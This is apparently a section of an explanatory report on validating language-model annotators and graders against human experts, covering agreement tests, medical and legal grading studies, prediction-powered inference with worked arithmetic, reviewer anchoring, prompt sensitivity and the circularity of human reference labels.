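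Results depended heavily on the task, as every model passed on restaurant reviews but none passed on hate speech or persuasiveness. In a dataset about loneliness, human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90. Replacing one of the three human labels with a model's label reduced alpha to 0.61 or lower.

Even random labels can pass the test when the human annotators hardly agree with one another, because their agreement is already too low to fall much. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha among the human annotators is at least 0.2.

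A model that passes on one kind of item may also fail on another. *BenGER* (2026) applied Calderon's test to a model that graded solutions to German legal problems, using one expert's grades as the reference. It reported that the model passed on solutions written by people, with a winning rate of 60%, but won none of the comparisons on solutions written by language models. Validating the model on students' work would therefore not have justified using it to grade chatbots.

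### Model graders and experts

Much of the evidence on expert-level labelling comes from grading language models. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, the set of health conversations on which physicians had judged replies, with its GPT-4.1 model as the grader. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the grader's agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another.

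Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Physicians judged that replies met the criteria 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their judgments. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore checks graders separately on the criteria physicians marked "not met". Another safeguard is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44 on this measure, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

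Later model graders scored higher than physicians in one comparison on the same data and lower in another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a model that anyone can download, and 0.672 for physicians measured against their colleagues. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which examined 52 HealthBench cases, model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on a similar measure, and physicians scored 0.728. The second comparison is small and may have included cases that were harder for the models.

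Two graders that match physicians about equally well may still give different marks. When Gemma graded one of OpenAI's models, its marks were 6.9 percentage points higher than those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. On a set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, Gemma's marks were 6.4 points lower, so no single adjustment would make the two sets of marks comparable.

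*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI test, covers work such as legal documents and sales forecasts from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and each comparison takes them more than an hour. An automated grader built for the test agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The scoring gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie, so a grader that called everything a tie would get at least 50%.

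The automated grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues relate this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. Such a bias would matter more than slightly more random errors, because it could change which company's model ranked first. The researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

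In the most detailed study from 2026, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared eight models with physicians on five kinds of clinical task. The table shows the best model's agreement with physicians on each:

| Task | Best model | Its agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
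| NEJM Healer teaching cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Management decisions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

The table makes the models look more reliable than they would be in practice, because a developer would not know in advance which one to choose. On the landmark cases, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with physicians only 28–30% of the time. Claude was the harshest of the three leading models on the case conferences and the most lenient on the emergency cases. Unlike Patwardhan and colleagues, Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency for these models to favour their own answers.

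They then trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points and reached the physicians' own level on three of the five tasks. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. A few expert labels can therefore teach a model a panel's standard and habits. The researchers suggest that one of PrecepTron's generous marks may reflect the leniency of the physician whose scores it was trained on.

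*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Its grader had a macro F1 of 0.930 against the majority of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 against two colleagues, whose disagreements a fourth physician settled. The comparison is fairly even because both references amount to a majority of three. However, all the answers came from one model, and the grader might do worse on another model's answers, just as the grader in *BenGER* did worse on machine-written solutions than on human-written ones.

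On tasks with detailed criteria, good model graders now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. These figures don't measure how often the graders or the experts are right.

### Correcting a percentage with 1,000 human labels

Sometimes a developer needs only a percentage and can tolerate mistakes in individual labels. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of a website's posts contain misinformation. A model can label all the posts, and people can label a small random sample to find out how far off the model is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general method for this that makes no assumptions about how the model works.

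For a percentage, the calculation is simple. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026),

corrected share = p̂ − (1/m) Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ),

where p̂ is the share of all items that the model labels positive, m is the number of items people have also labelled, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the model's and the person's labels for item j, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The last term is the model's average excess over people.

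Suppose a model labels 30% of 100,000 posts positive. In a random sample of 1,000 of those posts, the model labels 31% positive and people label 25% positive. Measured against the human labels, the model is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 posts is 30 − 6 = 24%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 25%. The corrected figure is lower because the model labels 31% of the sample positive, compared with 30% of the full set. The method uses the 100,000 machine labels to correct for this chance difference.

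How much the machine labels help depends on how often they differ from the human ones. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), or 1.37 percentage points. Suppose the model and the people disagree on 100 of the 1,000 posts, with the model choosing "positive" on 80 of them and the people choosing it on the other 20. The standard error then falls to about 0.99 points. Reaching that precision without the model would take about 1,900 human labels, so the website needs about 900 fewer.

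If they disagree on 200 posts instead, split 130 to 70, the standard error is 1.41 points, and the website would have got a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's labels by an adjustable weight, where 0 removes their effect and 1 gives the original method. A weight of 0.5 would reduce the standard error here to about 1.18 points.

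The sample has to represent the full set. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's bias cancels because its averages on the small sample and the large set estimate the same quantity. That would no longer be true if people labelled only the posts they found interesting, or only posts in one language.

The people's bias does not cancel. Let t be the true share of positive posts, a the model's bias and b the bias of the people. On average, the model's share is t + a and the people's is t + b. The correction subtracts the difference between them:

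(t + a) − [(t + a) − (t + b)] = t + b.

The method removes the model's bias but none of the human annotators' bias. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), which adapts the method to labels that arrive one at a time, states that it estimates the average human label.

Suppose the model in the example was right about every post. The sample then contained 310 positive posts, of which people noticed only 250, and the correction changed an accurate estimate of 30% to 24%. The wrong estimate also looks precise. Its standard error is about 0.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22.5% to 25.5%, well below the true rate.

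Correcting the percentage also leaves the individual labels unchanged, so training a new model on the 100,000 machine labels would still mean training it on all the machine's mistakes. If the machine's bias differs between groups of posts, such as political and medical ones, each group needs its own human sample.

### People who check machine labels

Many projects instead have a person review each machine label. This is faster than labelling from scratch but less safe than it seems, because people tend to accept the labels they are shown. Psychologists call this anchoring.

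*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured agreement among five annotators per text. Without help, all five chose the same labels for 8% of the texts. When GPT's suggested labels were already highlighted, this rose to 38%. Because the annotators had all seen the same suggestions, the higher agreement does not show that the labels were better.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI system's output but had planted the errors themselves, so they knew the right answers. Each person checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted, and four of those were wrong.

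Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to correct them. This second group marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to mark figures as wrong, much like a higher criterion in signal detection.

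People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because the sceptics overlooked fewer errors. A bonus for the best performers made no consistent difference, and neither did seeing three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start.

The kind of error mattered most. People caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Reviewers may therefore remove a machine's obvious slips but approve figures that break the rules. However, the rule-based questions were harder, and everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these errors people would have made by themselves.

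A developer can avoid anchoring by having annotators record their own labels before they see the model's, as was done in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what short texts reveal about their speakers. This is slower than correcting suggestions, but a small validation sample needs few labels.

Whether people see the machine labels first also matters for prediction-powered inference, which depends on the difference between human and machine labels. In the example, the model's share was 6 points above the people's. If people had seen the model's labels first and been persuaded enough to halve that gap, the measured difference would have been 3 points, and the corrected share 27% instead of 24%.

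### Labels that depend on the prompt

Machine annotators do not get tired, but changing their instructions can change their labels. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla, using 5,000 social media comments. Three graduate students had voted to give each comment one of six labels, such as "violence", "propaganda" or "not hateful".

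The researchers told each model to label the comments as an annotator with a certain identity, then changed the identity and compared the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels differed 31% of the time between "journalist" and "not journalist". Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, gave different labels for "female" and "not female" less than 1% of the time. The two models can't be ranked fairly on these figures because the identity pairs differ, but larger models were not reliably more stable across the study.

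Hasan and colleagues treat any such change as bias. That is too strict, because people from different groups also disagree about what is hateful, and a model told to answer as a woman may be following the instruction. Changes caused by rewording the instructions are harder to defend. The researchers wrote four versions, from a single sentence to a list with examples, and some models gave inconsistent labels across them.

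Most models also wrote explanations that closely resembled human ones, even when the models' labels were wrong. A developer who read a few explanations to check the labels would probably have been reassured without good reason.

All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the newer models that Omar and colleagues tested also failed on hate speech, in a different dataset. A sensible precaution is to settle on the instructions before validating the model, and to validate it again if they change.

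### The circularity objection

Developers want machine annotators partly because people make mistakes, yet they validate the machines by comparing them with people. If a machine became better than the human annotators, developers might count its improvements as errors. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for labels chosen from a list, a model that reproduces the annotators' majority vote gets the best possible score in their test, so a model that avoided the majority's mistakes would score lower.

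How much this matters depends on whether annotators' errors are correlated. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time on a question with two answers, and their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, while a perfect model agrees with each of them on 80%. In this case, comparing agreement rates correctly ranks the model above the human annotators.

Suppose that each doctor is independently wrong on 70% of eyes with a single faint microaneurysm. Two doctors then agree on 58% of these eyes. A perfect model agrees with each doctor on only 30%, while a model that always misses the lesion agrees on 70%, so judging models by their agreement with doctors favours the worse one.

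Omar and colleagues checked their test against a set of everyday photographs with separately established labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The circularity did little harm there, probably because people rarely make the same mistake about whether a photograph shows a cat. The check was not fully independent, because people had also assigned the labels that served as the truth.

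A legal example is less reassuring. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. Five answers reached the right result without citing the decisive law, a case the official rules did not cover. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the models graded in or near the majority's range. Choosing a model by its agreement with the examiners would build in the majority's reading of the rules, although nobody had shown that the third examiner was wrong.

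Having models check one another does not solve the problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer grading criteria made models agree more with one another but no more with people.

A better remedy is to have experts adjudicate a sample of items on which the machine and the annotators disagree, without knowing which label came from which. When an expert reviewed such items for *WhoSaidIt*, the annotators' original labels were mostly correct but incomplete, with recall often only about 0.5. In several cases the model had found something that the annotators had missed. Recall would have been higher on a random sample, because these were items on which the annotators and the model had disagreed. Reviewing only disagreements also cannot reveal mistakes that both made, so the experts need to see some of the agreements too.

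A later outcome or tissue test, which ranks highest among reference standards, can reveal errors that people and machines share and help correct the earlier estimate. Suppose the 100,000 items are patients' scans instead of posts, and annotators label 24% of them diseased. The developer then has the annotators label scans from 100 patients with biopsy-confirmed disease, without telling them the biopsy results. If they recognise 81 of the 100 and never label a healthy patient diseased, the true share is about 24 / 0.81, or 30%. With only 100 patients, the uncertainty range is wide, at roughly 27% to 33%, but it now includes the right answer. The 100 patients must also resemble the diseased patients in the full set. If doctors ordered biopsies mainly for obvious cases, annotators would recognise more of them than usual, and the estimate would still be too low.

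When no outcome is available, developers can make items with known answers by inserting a mistake into a correct program, or a false figure into an accurate report, and checking whether the annotator finds it. This works equally well for people and machines, and it costs little. The result depends on which mistakes the developer thinks to insert. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of misspelt figures but missed more than two thirds of the errors that required understanding the rules, which a test with only misspelt figures would not have revealed.
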